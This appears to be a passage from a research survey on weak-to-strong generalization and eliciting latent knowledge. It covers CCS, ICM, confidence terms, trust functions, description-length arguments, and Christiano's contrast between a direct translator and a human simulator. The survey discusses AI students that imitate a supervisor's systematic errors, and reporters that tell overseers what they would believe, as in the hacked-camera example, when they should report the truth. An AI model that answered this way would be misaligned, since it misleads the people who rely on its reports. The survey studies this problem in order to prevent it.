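Differences between student and supervisor may be more informative before the student has seen any weak labels. Goel and colleagues argue that a student that starts at 60% accuracy can reach 75% by learning from a 70% accurate supervisor because the two models have learned different things, which training can combine. They measured how similar the models' mistakes were before weak-to-strong training, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. The improvement depended on how well the student's knowledge complemented the supervisor's, beyond what the supervisor's accuracy could explain. However, their similarity measure adjusts for each model's accuracy, so computing it requires correct answers.

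*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proposes a measure that needs no labels. It compares the student's and supervisor's internal representations of the same inputs and estimates how much of the student's representation is missing from the supervisor's. The less is missing, the better the student should do. The paper tests the measure with 150 supervisors on molecular tasks, and with 22 and 28 supervisors in two sets of experiments on language tasks. The measure correlated strongly with the trained student's performance, even when the researchers finetuned entire language models.

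Each set of experiments used one strong model and varied the supervisor. The measure could therefore help someone decide which supervisor should train a given model. It can't help them choose between two students that started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same supervisor, because it has the same value for both.

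## Consistency and confidence as signs of truth

Without an answer key, one can still check whether a student's answers contradict one another and how confidently the student gives them. Burns and colleagues suggest consistency as one property that the right kind of student should have, ranging from obeying basic logic to giving compatible answers under many different prompts. Using consistency to choose among students assumes that the student whose answers fit together better is more likely to be right, since true answers never contradict one another.

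Logic alone doesn't support the second half of that sentence. Suppose a student judges 100 claims and their negations, or 200 statements in all. If it accepts both statements in a pair, or rejects both, it is right about one and wrong about the other. If it accepts one and rejects the other, it is either right about both or wrong about both. A student that contradicts itself on 20 pairs therefore gets between 20 and 180 of the 200 statements right, an accuracy of 10% to 90%. For a student that never contradicts itself, the range is 0 to 100%, so consistency doesn't rule out errors.

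### Contrast-consistent search

The best-known method based on consistency is contrast-consistent search (CCS), from Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. It looks for answers in a model's activations, the numbers that the network computes internally as it reads a text. For each yes/no question, the researchers write two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and record the activations for both. They subtract the average "Yes" activations from each "Yes" statement, and do the same for "No", to remove the effect of the last word itself. They then train a probe, a small classifier that turns activations into a probability that the statement is true. If p⁺ is the probability for the "Yes" statement and p⁻ the probability for the "No" statement, the training loss for each question is:

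loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, so a probe could make it zero by answering 50% to everything. The second term therefore penalises uncertain answers. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.05, and probabilities of 1 and 0 give zero.

CCS was 71.2% accurate on average across five models and ten datasets. Asking the models directly, with a correction for any bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on correct answers reached 83.7%. In one model, a prompt that began with wrongly answered questions reduced the accuracy of direct answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS still reached 83.8%. This suggested that CCS could recover correct answers from a model even when its outputs are wrong. However, prompts with correctly answered questions had similar effects, so the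 unusual format may have caused the drop, rather than the wrong answers.

The loss doesn't determine which of the probe's two verdicts means "yes", because a probe with zero loss still has zero loss if every verdict is swapped. The same ambiguity arises with three judges whose errors are independent. Burns, Ye and colleagues reported whichever reading was more accurate, which requires a small amount of ground truth. They also describe how compound statements could resolve the ambiguity in principle, since "A and B" is true only if A and B are both true.

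### What the supervisor would say

Truth is not the only thing that reaches zero loss. Let h be 1 if the supervisor would answer "yes" to a question and 0 if it would answer "no". A probe that predicts the supervisor has p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h, so its loss is:

[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0 + 0

The calculation never uses the right answer, so it works equally well if h records whether the question has an even number of letters. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in Theorem 1 of *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that for any yes/no property of the questions, some probe reports that property and has the lowest possible loss.

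Farquhar and colleagues' second theorem covers probes with imperfect losses. Any probe can be changed to give any alternative set of answers by replacing p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻ wherever its answers differ from the alternative ones. The new probe has exactly the same loss, provided that the loss treats high and low probabilities symmetrically. The original loss doesn't quite do this, so they use a corrected version.

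These theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training finds them or that a simple probe can express them. CCS might still find the truth if truth is the most salient feature, meaning the one that training or probing picks up most readily from the activations. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding other features to the prompts of a 70-billion-parameter model:

- They ended each film review with "Banana" or "Shed" at random. CCS and two other unsupervised methods then did no better than chance at classifying the reviews as positive or negative. The other two methods detected the random word instead, as did many of the CCS probes.
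- They added a sentence giving the opinion of a character called Alice, again at random. All three methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment.
- They gave examples in which Alice always misclassified texts about companies, because she dislikes capitalism, and classified other texts correctly. On new texts about companies, almost half the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer. They were accurate on other topics.

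The third experiment is the closest to weak-to-strong training, because Alice is a supervisor who makes a systematic error. The probes that learned her error differed from the others only in their random starting values. The other two methods mostly gave the correct topic, so this result is less general than those of the first two experiments. The probes may also represent something other than Alice's beliefs. In the second experiment, for example, they could be detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" appears twice.

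CCS also mostly gave the same results as a method that doesn't use consistency and finds the direction in which activations vary most. This suggests that CCS's successes come largely from the paired statements, which make truth easier to detect, rather than from the consistency condition.

One reply is that a model probably has only a few features that behave like truth, so people could list them and pick the right one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that there are so few. A model that predicts internet text would benefit from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each set of beliefs could be consistent. Even with a short list, if the truth and a careful expert's conclusions differ only on questions that nobody can check, people could not tell the two apart.

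### Internal coherence maximization

A stronger version of the consistency assumption is that true labels help to predict one another. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use it in an algorithm called internal coherence maximization (ICM), which searches for the labels with the highest score:

score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

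Mutual predictability measures how well the model predicts each label from all the others. It is the sum of the log probabilities that the model gives to each item's label after seeing the other labelled items. The constant α sets its weight. The contradictions are simple, such as marking two different answers to the same maths problem as correct.

The search typically starts with eight randomly labelled items. At each step, the model chooses the most probable label for another item, given the labels so far, and the algorithm repairs any contradictions this causes. The algorithm keeps the change if the score rises and sometimes keeps it if the score falls, though this becomes less likely as the search goes on. The researchers then finetune the model on the finished labels.

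| Task | Accuracy with ICM labels | Accuracy with other labels | Accuracy of CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking maths solutions | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) | 67.0% |
| Common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) | 63.0% |
| Choosing the better chatbot reply | 68.0% | 65.5% (crowd workers' labels) | 53.0% |
| Predicting an author's gender | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) | not tested |

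Wen, Ankner and colleagues also used a version of ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it scored as well as an assistant trained with production-quality human labels. Another model, which scored the replies, rated it higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding. These results are much stronger than those of CCS and show that labels chosen for their consistency with each other, according to a model, can sometimes replace correct answers.

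The gender task shows that perfectly consistent judges can still often be wrong. The task was to decide which of two blog posts was written by a man, where the other was written by a woman. The only consistency rule was that a judge must choose the same post when the order is swapped. Five human annotators satisfied this rule perfectly, but they were right only 60% of the time on the test items and 53.8% on the training items. Counting contradictions alone would have given them the same score as a judge who was always right.

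ICM's results depend mostly on mutual predictability. Removing the consistency rule made them only moderately worse on common misconceptions. On chatbot replies, however, the rule was essential because without it the search gave every item the same label, a result that is highly predictable but useless.

To find the method's limits, the researchers invented a preference for poems that mention the sun. They generated pairs of poems in which only one mentioned it, and told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance. A model that saw enough labels based on the sun could presumably predict the rest, since they follow a simple rule. But nothing led the search to that rule, because the model's idea of a good poem has little to do with the sun. Mutual predictability can therefore help find a concept that the model already associates with the task, but it can't show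 whether that is the concept people want.

ICM can score the supervisor's opinions above the truth if they are easier to predict. Suppose a model predicts each true label from the other true labels with probability 0.90, and each of the supervisor's labels from the supervisor's other labels with probability 0.95. Over 100 items, mutual predictability is −10.5 for the truth and −5.1 for the supervisor, so ICM gives the supervisor's labels the higher score if neither set contains contradictions. If the two probabilities were swapped, the true labels would score higher. People are often quite predictable, so a model may predict their opinions more easily than the facts.

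### When the supervisor contradicts itself

Consistency is more useful when the supervisor is incoherent, because a coherent student can't copy such a supervisor exactly. Suppose the supervisor judges 100 claims and their negations. It is right about both statements in 60 pairs, wrong about both in 10, and contradicts itself in the other 30. Its accuracy is 75%. A coherent student might copy the first 70 pairs, but it has to change one of the supervisor's two answers in each of the other 30. What this does to its accuracy depends on how often it changes the wrong one:

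| Contradictory pairs that the student resolves correctly | Student accuracy |
|---|---|
| 24 of 30 | 84% |
| 15 of 30 | 75% |
| 9 of 30 | 69% |

A coherent student therefore has to disagree with the supervisor on some answers, but coherence doesn't ensure that its changes are correct. A strong pretrained model may well resolve most contradictions correctly, which would be an advantage over its supervisor. But an imitator could also be coherent, for instance by keeping whichever of the two answers the supervisor is more confident in. And in the 10 pairs where the supervisor is coherent but wrong, a student can copy both answers and still be consistent.

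More consistency rules would catch more errors. For example, a rule that irrelevant sentences must not change an answer would expose a supervisor that is wrong only about long texts. Each rule is also information about the truth. If people knew enough rules to link every yes/no item to every other, only two sets of answers would satisfy them all, and one known correct answer would be enough to show which set was right. But people may not be able to supply such rules for difficult items, such as programs with subtle flaws.

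### Reinforcing the student's own answers

Confidence is the other property that needs no answer key. The assumption is that a student is surer of answers it has worked out correctly than of mistakes it has picked up from its supervisor. Burns and colleagues' confidence term uses this during training. As Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, write it, the student learns to match the following target instead of the weak label alone:

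target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's own answer

Here the weak label is the supervisor's probability of "yes", the student's own answer is its current prediction converted to 0 or 1, and α is the weight of the confidence term. Suppose the student gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and the supervisor gives it 0.3. Ordinary finetuning pulls the student towards 0.3. With α at 0.5, the target is 0.65, so the student becomes less sure but keeps its answer. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.825, so the student becomes slightly surer even though the supervisor favours "no". The term has the same effect when the student is wrong and the supervisor is right.

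Burns and colleagues found that this term raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% when the weakest model supervised the strongest. Students trained with it copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, and in a few cases they matched the ground truth more often than they matched the weak labels they were trained on. The term also reduced the harm from training too long. With it, choosing when to stop by ground truth instead of by the weak labels raised PGR by only about 5 points.

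The confidence term made results slightly worse for smaller students. It also gave little or no benefit when the student was only a little stronger than its supervisor, or when larger models did worse on a task even with correct labels. Lang, Huang and Li report a clear failure on questions about short passages. A supervisor based on the small model GPT-2 was 64.9% accurate. A much larger student reached 65.9% with ordinary finetuning but only 62.2% with the confidence term, a PGR of about −11%. When a better supervisor trained the same student on the same task, the term raised accuracy from 80.9% to 82.5%. The researchers needed correct answers to tell whether the term had helped or hurt.

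### Why an imitator can be more confident

Suppose a strong model is 60% sure of the true answer to each of 100 hard questions, and 95% sure of what its supervisor would say. One student reports the model's best guess about the truth, and another reports its prediction of the supervisor's answer. Both are well calibrated, so the first is right on about 60 questions, and the second correctly predicts about 95 of the supervisor's answers. If the supervisor is right on 45 of the questions, the second student is right on between 40 and 50, but a rule that picks the more confident student would still choose this imitator over the more accurate student.

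This could easily happen with questions on which people share a misconception, because the truth may take specialist knowledge while the popular answer is easy to predict. The confidence term succeeded with students that seem to have found their supervisors' errors fairly hard to copy, although Burns and colleagues report that it can also help when errors are easy to copy.

Using confidence only if it is calibrated requires knowing which answers are right, because calibration means that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The weak labels show only how often the student agrees with its supervisor. Suppose a student gives 100 answers with 80% confidence and agrees with the supervisor on exactly 80 of them. If the supervisor is right on 70 of the 100, the student may be right on anywhere from 50 to 90.

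A check against weak labels can also make a good student look bad. Suppose another student is 90% confident and right 90% of the time, the supervisor is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The two would agree on only 66% of items, so this well-calibrated student would look badly overconfident, while one that had copied the supervisor would look much better.

### Learning which answers to trust

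Some researchers instead use correct answers to other questions to learn how confidence relates to accuracy. Lang, Huang and Li train a classifier to predict whether the strong model knows the answer to a question. If the predicted probability is above 0.8, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise it trains on the weak label, adjusted towards the labels of similar questions. On the passages where the confidence term had done harm, this method reached a PGR of 15%. It also did better than the confidence term on two other datasets, and on all three when the supervisor was stronger.

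The classifier had learned from science questions with known answers, and how well it worked on other questions varied. AUROC here is the chance that the classifier gives a higher score to a question the model answers correctly than to one it gets wrong, so random guessing would give 50%. The classifier scored 89% on another set of science questions and 79% on questions about passages, but 48% on maths word problems. Training it on maths problems raised the last figure to 69%, so the model's activations contained some of the relevant information, which the classifier had not learned to use from science questions.

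Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, apply a similar idea to the supervisor. Their trust function is a small network that estimates from the supervisor's activations whether the supervisor's label is correct. They train it on a dataset with known answers, then train the student only on the labels it rates most likely to be correct. Recovery is the improvement over the untrained student as a share of the improvement that correct labels would bring. For a 13-billion-parameter student answering general-knowledge questions, recovery was 12% with randomly chosen weak labels, 18% with the supervisor's most confident labels, and 96% with labels chosen by the trust function.

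The method also worked on competition mathematics, where one supervisor solved fewer than 5% of the test problems but its students recovered more than 90% of the improvement. These strong results suggest that activations can be a much better guide to accuracy than a model's stated or measured confidence. However, choosing labels by the supervisor's confidence worked slightly better for one of the chess students.

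The trust function transferred well between datasets with the same kind of answer but did worse when the format changed, for instance from multiple-choice questions to chess. To keep the share of wrong labels below 10%, the researchers chose the threshold using a small set of correct answers from the new task. In chess, the function also tended to select easier puzzles, which is sensible for training but provides less evidence about the hardest ones. Neither method is strictly label-free unless we assume that confidence or activations relate to accuracy in the same way on the new task.

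### Rewarding confidence

Other researchers train models to become more certain of their answers. Wen, Ankner and colleagues cite two such studies from 2025, *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* and *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*. Both focus on mathematics or coding and use particular Qwen models. Even random rewards can raise Qwen models' scores on some benchmarks, probably because their pretraining data included similar problems, so their improvements are hard to interpret. Wen, Ankner and colleagues mostly used Llama models, which don't show this effect.

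Rewarding confidence can raise accuracy without adding any information about the truth. Suppose a model answers correctly 60% of the time on each of 70 questions and 40% of the time on each of another 30. Its average accuracy is 54%. If training makes it always give whichever answer it already gave more often, it gets the first 70 questions right and the other 30 wrong, so its accuracy rises to 70%. Asking the original model each question many times and taking its most common answer would produce the same improvement without training.

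However, the model is now completely confident in 30 wrong answers, so its confidence no longer helps identify them. If it had originally preferred the supervisor's answers, the same training would have made it imitate the supervisor more reliably. Real training is more complicated, because learning about one question can change the answers to others.

### Stress tests

Most tests of these methods use datasets in which truth is unusually easy to find. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built harder datasets in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They tested CCS, related probes, and a variant of ICM that needs less compute, in which the model repeatedly relabels the data using its own earlier labels as examples. They also tested a probe trained on correct answers to the easy task of comparing the sizes of numbers.

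Their first challenge is a feature that is more salient than truth. The models had to choose the correct solution to a maths problem from two options, and the researchers added a distraction that favoured one option at random. When the prompt said that a professor agreed with one of the answers, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 points. Extra punctuation changed the accuracy of most methods by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The researchers also asked which of a set of political statements were factually correct, but nearly all the methods gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy.

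The professor's opinion is the most worrying of these features for weak-to-strong training, because a method that follows it will tend to select a student that imitates its supervisor. Sensitivity to punctuation would mostly add noise.

The second challenge is unbalanced data. In one test, the models had to distinguish malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method that used these sequences had an AUROC above 0.75. The probe trained on comparing numbers, which doesn't use them, reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one.

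Unbalanced data can cause a particular problem for CCS. If every claim in the training set is true, every statement ending in "Yes" is true and every one ending in "No" is false. CCS subtracts the average of each group to remove the effect of the last word, which in this case can also remove the information about truth. On maths solutions, CCS got much worse when all the training solutions were correct. But it did as well as usual or better when they were all incorrect, which is surprising because the same reasoning applies.

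Burns and colleagues' confidence term would have a similar problem, because it treats half of each batch as positive. In a batch of 100 command sequences where only one is malicious, the term would reinforce at least 49 false alarms.

The third challenge is questions with no correct answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political value judgements, such as claims about how the law should treat gun ownership. A good method would score the maths solutions as clearly right or clearly wrong and give the value judgements intermediate scores. The researchers measured how much of the total variation in scores came from the maths. This share would be close to 100% for an ideal method and 50% for one that treated both kinds of claim alike. Every unsupervised or easy-to-hard method scored below 60%, including some that were good at recognising correct maths solutions. The methods'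 confidence was therefore little help in telling which questions had a correct answer.

Two remedies sometimes helped, but neither worked reliably across the three challenges. The first was to combine 128 or 256 probes, in the hope that some had found the truth. Some of these combinations were the only methods that followed factual accuracy more closely than political leaning on the political statements. The second was to use correct answers from the easy task to help train a CCS probe or to help decide how much weight to give each probe.

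Even these results may be optimistic. For the fully unsupervised probes, the researchers used correct answers to decide which direction meant "true", and they chose which layer of the model to read by how well CCS did on the unmodified maths problems. They also didn't test finetuned students. Weak labels might help a finetuned student identify the intended task, which the unsupervised methods had to work out from the prompt. But those labels would also make the supervisor's opinion more salient, like the professor's opinion in the maths problems.

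## Whether the truth or the supervisor is simpler to learn

Neural networks tend to learn simple solutions before complicated ones. If the truth is simpler to learn than the supervisor, a student may learn the truth even though imitation would fit the weak labels better. Someone choosing between finished students could also pick the simpler one, and neither approach would require the right answers.

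*A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* gives arguments for both sides. The argument that the truth is simpler to learn is that a capable model already has an accurate picture of the world, so it only needs a simple way to put that picture into words. The research group EleutherAI argues similarly, in Bayesian terms, that the labels are stronger evidence for the supervisor's rules of thumb than for the truth, but that the student has a higher prior on the truth. The argument that the supervisor is simpler to learn is that a model that predicts events in the world often has to predict people too. It could reuse that ability to imitate them, whereas putting its own picture into words might require a new ability.

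### The trade-off in bits

"Simpler" can be defined precisely as having a shorter description length, the number of bits needed to write a model down in an agreed code. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) notes that at most 2^k models can have a description of k bits or fewer. Because short descriptions are scarce, one that fits a lot of data is unlikely to do so by luck.

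Few models fit noisy labels exactly, so Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use a total with two parts:

total = bits to describe the model + bits to describe the labels, given the model

Encoding a label to which the model gave probability p takes −log₂ p bits. That is 0 bits if p is 100%, 1 bit if p is 50%, and more if p is lower. Choosing the model with the smallest total, counting both the bits that describe the model and the bits that encode the labels, is equivalent to Bayesian reasoning with a prior that halves for every extra bit in the model's description.

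Suppose that 3,000 of 10,000 weak labels are wrong. One student knows the right answers and treats the errors as random noise, so it gives each right answer a probability of 0.7. Encoding the labels with its predictions takes 0.515 bits for each of the 7,000 correct labels and 1.737 bits for each of the 3,000 wrong ones, or about 8,813 bits in total. An imitator that predicts every label exactly needs no bits for the labels. The imitator therefore has the smaller total if describing it takes fewer than 8,813 more bits than describing the first student. That is about as much information as 1,100 characters of plain text.

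The last two columns below show how many extra bits an exact imitator can use and still come out ahead.

| Share of labels that are wrong | Bits per label | 10,000 labels | 1 million labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.881 | 8,813 | 881,000 |
| 10% | 0.469 | 4,690 | 469,000 |
| 1% | 0.081 | 808 | 80,800 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 114 | 11,400 |

A model has to be described only once, but if the supervisor's errors are systematic, an imitator saves bits on every label. With enough labels, imitation therefore gives the shorter total description at any error rate above zero, and cleaner labels only increase the number needed. If there are no errors, the imitator saves nothing, and the model with the shorter description is simpler overall, however many labels there are.

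A student can benefit from imitating the supervisor only in part. In the earlier example of 10,000 code snippets, the engineer passed 180 of the 200 that had a certain timing bug and judged the rest correctly. A student that knows the truth needs about 1,300 bits to encode the engineer's labels if it treats those 180 errors as random noise, but only about 94 if it also knows that the engineer passes nine in ten of these bugs. The exception is worth adding if it takes fewer than about 1,200 bits to describe, and one short English sentence would be enough. The student already has to recognise the bug to know the truth, so this kind of imitation takes little extra information for the students that know the most.

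The result is different if the supervisor's errors are random. The student can then learn nothing about the supervisor except its error rate, so to reproduce the labels it must store a list of the 3,000 wrong ones. The list takes about 8,800 bits, which cancels the saving. It grows with every new batch of labels and doesn't help on new items. The truth-tracking student therefore keeps its advantage however many labels there are. When a supervisor's errors are partly random and partly systematic, only the systematic part favours imitation.

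### What trained networks do

Marty and colleagues tested whether neural networks actually make this trade-off. They trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5, using images from several sources. Each image contained three clues:

- the shape of the digit, which determined the answer;
- its colour, which was easy to learn but related to the answer differently in different sources;
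- a watermark, which showed which source the image came from but required the network to memorise many patterns.

To estimate the description length of each solution, the researchers shuffled all the clues but one and measured how quickly a network learned from that one. A solution counts as simple if a network can learn it from few examples. They then predicted how many training images a network would need before it switched from one clue to another. The correlation between the predicted and actual numbers was 0.976.

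In one set of experiments, networks relied on colour when trained on few images and on the digit when trained on more. In another, they relied most on the digit with a moderate number of images, and turned to the watermark as the number grew. The second set resembles weak-to-strong training if the digit represents the truth and the watermark represents whatever makes the supervisor's errors predictable. Under that analogy, more data first helps the student and then harms it. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, the students' accuracy also rose and then fell during training, although there could be other reasons for that.

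This is good evidence that simplicity bias works roughly as the theory predicts, at least in networks trained from scratch on simple images with cleanly separated clues, though real networks switched more gradually than predicted and used both clues for a while. The experiments don't show whether the truth or the supervisor is simpler for a language model to learn. The weak labels are enough to measure how quickly a student learns to predict its supervisor, but measuring how quickly it learns the truth would require correct answers.

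### Simpler in which language?

The length of a description depends on the language it is written in. Any general-purpose programming language can run programs written in another if it first loads an interpreter, so the shortest description in one language is longer than the shortest in the other by at most the length of the interpreter. This result is called the invariance theorem. Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff induction* that for any particular sequence of data, the difference between two languages can still be any size, depending on which two we choose. This weakens the claim, sometimes made, that the theorem makes simplicity objective.

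For example, one language could have a one-bit instruction for "what the supervisor would say", which would make imitation very simple, and another could have a one-bit instruction for the right answer. Calling the truth simpler therefore assumes that a particular choice of language is appropriate. Sterkenburg notes that simplicity is relative to a language just as high probability is relative to a probability distribution. If the supervisor makes systematic errors, enough labels will favour imitation whatever the language. If the labels are perfect, which one is favoured depends on the language, however many labels there are.

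How simple a solution is for a finetuned model to learn depends largely on what the model has already learned. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining makes complex solutions easier to learn, because the model already has much of what they require. This could help a student learn the truth from few labels. But a model trained on a great deal of human writing has also learned much of what it needs to imitate people, so the question is whether pretraining helps more with learning the truth or with learning to imitate.

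Christiano's essay *A problem and three ideas* illustrates the pessimistic answer with invented numbers. A model of the world takes a trillion bits to describe. A component that answers questions honestly adds 10,000 bits, because it has to define words in terms of the model's own concepts. A component that predicts what people would say adds only 1,000, because the model of the world already contains people who know what the words mean. The imitator is therefore 9,000 bits shorter, even before counting errors in the labels.

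If the two numbers were swapped, the truth-tracking student would have a lead of 9,000 bits. With 30% of the labels systematically wrong, it would still be slightly ahead after 10,000 labels, but the imitator would overtake it after about 10,200. A prior that favours the truth can therefore determine the outcome on one dataset but not on a slightly larger one.

Christiano proposes a way to remove the imitator's initial advantage. A model would have both components, and they would have to agree on a large set of questions with correct answers. The calculation goes as follows:

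1. Describe half of the world model and both components, which takes half a trillion bits plus 11,000.
2. Fill in the other half, including the people. Only about one in 2^10,000 ways of doing this would produce people who use words as the honest component does.
3. The requirement that the components agree rules out all the others, which saves 10,000 bits.

The total is a trillion bits plus 1,000, the same as for the imitator alone. This only produces a tie, so Christiano suggests breaking it with questions that a simple labelling process gets wrong and a more careful one gets right. A model that imitates the simple process would then fail, but one that imitates the careful process would not. The method also requires clean data, since even a small advantage in fitting the labels eventually decides the outcome. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, a follow-up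 written after joint work with Christiano, identifies many problems with the proposal and ways to patch some of them.

Imitation may be simpler even for a model that doesn't otherwise need to predict people. *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* considers an AI whose concepts are very different from ours. The simplest way for it to translate its concepts into ours might be to generate a video of the scene and work out what a person's model of the world would need to contain to produce that video. Its answers would then be wrong whenever the video was misleading.

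### Why a Bayesian student might not imitate

The calculations for the exact imitator assume that the student can represent its supervisor exactly. Demski (2025) argues that even a stronger model may not be able to. Suppose a weak model considers two hypotheses about a series of coin flips, that they are all heads or that they are all tails, and gives each a probability of one half. If we draw labels from it one at a time, they will look like the flips of a fair coin. A student that contains both of these hypotheses, but not the hypothesis that the coin is fair, can't imitate the labels. Demski compares this to video game emulators, which need much more powerful hardware than the old consoles they reproduce.

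The example depends on how we draw the labels. A reader of the essay objected that a weak model that generates a whole series at once would produce either all heads or all tails, and a student with the same two hypotheses could imitate that. Another comment describes a supervisor whose answers are good 90% of the time and bad the rest. If the student can represent only "good" and "bad" behaviour, not a 90–10 mixture, it will learn the good behaviour because that fits the supervisor's answers best.

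Demski expects this protection to disappear as the gap between the models grows. A strong enough student will be able to represent the mixture and, with enough labels, should learn to imitate it. This could happen sooner if the student's pretraining data included many of the supervisor's outputs.

Demski proposes changing how the student learns from a label. Ordinary Bayesian updating treats each label as a fact and rules out everything that contradicts it. A softer update might only double the odds that the label is right. If a student thought "yes" twice as likely as "no", a "yes" label would then raise the odds of "yes" from 2:1 to 4:1, or from 67% to 80%. Doubling the odds for every label would still lead to imitation, only more slowly. Demski therefore also makes each new label count for less, which keeps the labels' total influence within a fixed limit.

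In the example with 30% errors, suppose that all the labels together count for at most 1,000 ordinary ones. The imitator can then gain at most 881 bits on the truth-tracking student, even with billions of labels. If the truth-tracking student starts more than 881 bits ahead, it stays ahead. But if the imitator is simpler from the start, as in Christiano's example, limiting the labels' influence doesn't correct that.

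The limit also reduces the evidence that helps a student identify the task. Random guessing has a loss of 1 bit per label, only 0.119 bits more than knowing the truth. The same 1,000 labels' worth of influence therefore provides at most 119 bits of evidence for the truth over guessing. A student that needs more evidence than that to identify the intended task won't learn it.

Demski describes the formal details as rushed and doesn't define how to measure a label's influence. The limit is meant to reflect how much evidence the supervisor really provides, which someone would have to judge without an answer key. Demski also sees no reason to think the method would make superhuman performance or good answers in unfamiliar settings more likely.

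### Penalising complexity and computation

When all the labels are correct, the direct translator and the human simulator fit them equally well. In their work on ELK, Christiano and colleagues look for a penalty that would favor the direct translator.

One option is to penalise complexity, because the simulator has to contain a whole human model of the world, including how its concepts relate to one another, while the translator only has to specify how each concept appears in the predictor. The translator's advantage might be greater if the reporter answers only one kind of question, such as where the diamond is. The translator would then need only a few concepts, but the simulator would still need the rest of the human model to work out what a person would believe.

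The counterexample is a very large predictor. The simulator's length depends only on the human model, which stays the same, but the translator gets longer as the predictor's concepts become more remote from ours. To count the people in a room, the translator might have to identify atoms from physical fields, then molecules, then solid objects. Christiano and colleagues concede that this example isn't particularly realistic, but note that existing networks are already complicated enough to make translation complex.

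A penalty on computation time seems more promising. The simulator has to reason through the human model to answer even one question, whereas the translator might be able to look up the answer. In a predictor with ten trillion variables, the lookup could still mean combining a huge number of them, but the predictor has already done the difficult reasoning, and the translator can reuse the results. This advantage may grow as predictors become more capable.

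Favoring faster reporters would help only if the training data included questions that take the simulator much more computation than the translator. An encrypted message wouldn't work, because neither could read it. People must also be confident of the answers, which makes it harder to find questions that are difficult for a simulation of a person. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether a clever dataset could meet both requirements. Speed also can't be the only criterion, because a table of all the training answers might be faster than either reporter.

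They also consider penalising a reporter for using variables that the predictor computes late. The simulator needs the predicted footage, which comes last, while the translator can use whatever represents the diamond itself. But suppose a thief first hacks the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. After the hack, it is predictable that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether the thief will take it. A reporter that answers as soon as it can predict either the truth or what people will believe would therefore say "safe" before the translator could answer.

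A penalty on answers that vary too little has a similar weakness. The Alignment Research Center points out that the earlier counterexample, a reporter that picks at random among the situations a person would consider possible, can use the predictor's internal state as its random seed. Its answers then change with that state without describing what the state represents. If the simulator is much shorter and faster than the translator, this reporter is too, so adding the other two penalties would not remove it.

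Another proposal trains a series of increasingly capable predictors, with a reporter for each, and penalises only the change from one reporter to the next, not each reporter's full length. The translator may be the simplest reporter for a small predictor, and updating it may then always be easier than switching to a simulator. The Alignment Research Center relates this to a common hope among machine-learning researchers that a system honest early in training will stay honest because small updates are enough to keep it so.

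The counterexample is a predictor that develops a second way of modelling the world alongside the first. The translator would need new definitions for this second model, even if the predictor hardly used it at first, and adding a simulator for the new part might be simpler. The reporter would then translate some of what the predictor knows and simulate a person's beliefs about the rest.

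## Whether looking inside the student can settle the question

Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorem covers only training strategies that depend on behaviour. They suggest that future work could use interpretability methods, which examine a model's internal workings, to provide feedback. A selection rule could use the same methods. If two students with the same architecture disagree about anything, their weights must differ, even if they agree on every item that people can check. A rule that reads weights or activations can therefore tell the students apart, but it would still need a way to identify which one tracks the truth.

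The simplest way to read activations is with a probe, a small classifier like the ones that CCS trains. A linear probe takes the activations at one layer of the model and computes:

probability of "true" = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The weights define a direction, and the further h lies along it, the higher the probability the probe assigns to "true". CCS searches for such a direction without labels, but most probes are trained on labelled statements.

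### The naming problem

A model's activations can contain several directions that look like truth. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* found that linear probes on a language model's activations could decode what various agents believed. A student trained on an engineer's verdicts might therefore represent both whether code is correct and whether the engineer would think so.

Suppose someone finds two directions in such a student. Both classify every program that people can check the same way, but on a program with a subtle flaw, one gives "correct" and the other "incorrect". One direction may track the truth and the other the engineer's opinion, but finding them doesn't show which is which. A few correct answers would solve this naming problem if the directions differed on some checkable programs. Because they agree on all of them, telling the directions apart is the same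 problem as telling a translator from a simulator, but within a single model.

The direction that represents the engineer's opinion would fit the weak labels better than the direction for the truth, because it also matches the engineer's systematic errors. Choosing a direction that gives different answers from the engineer's is not safe either, because that direction may represent the opinion of a more careful engineer.

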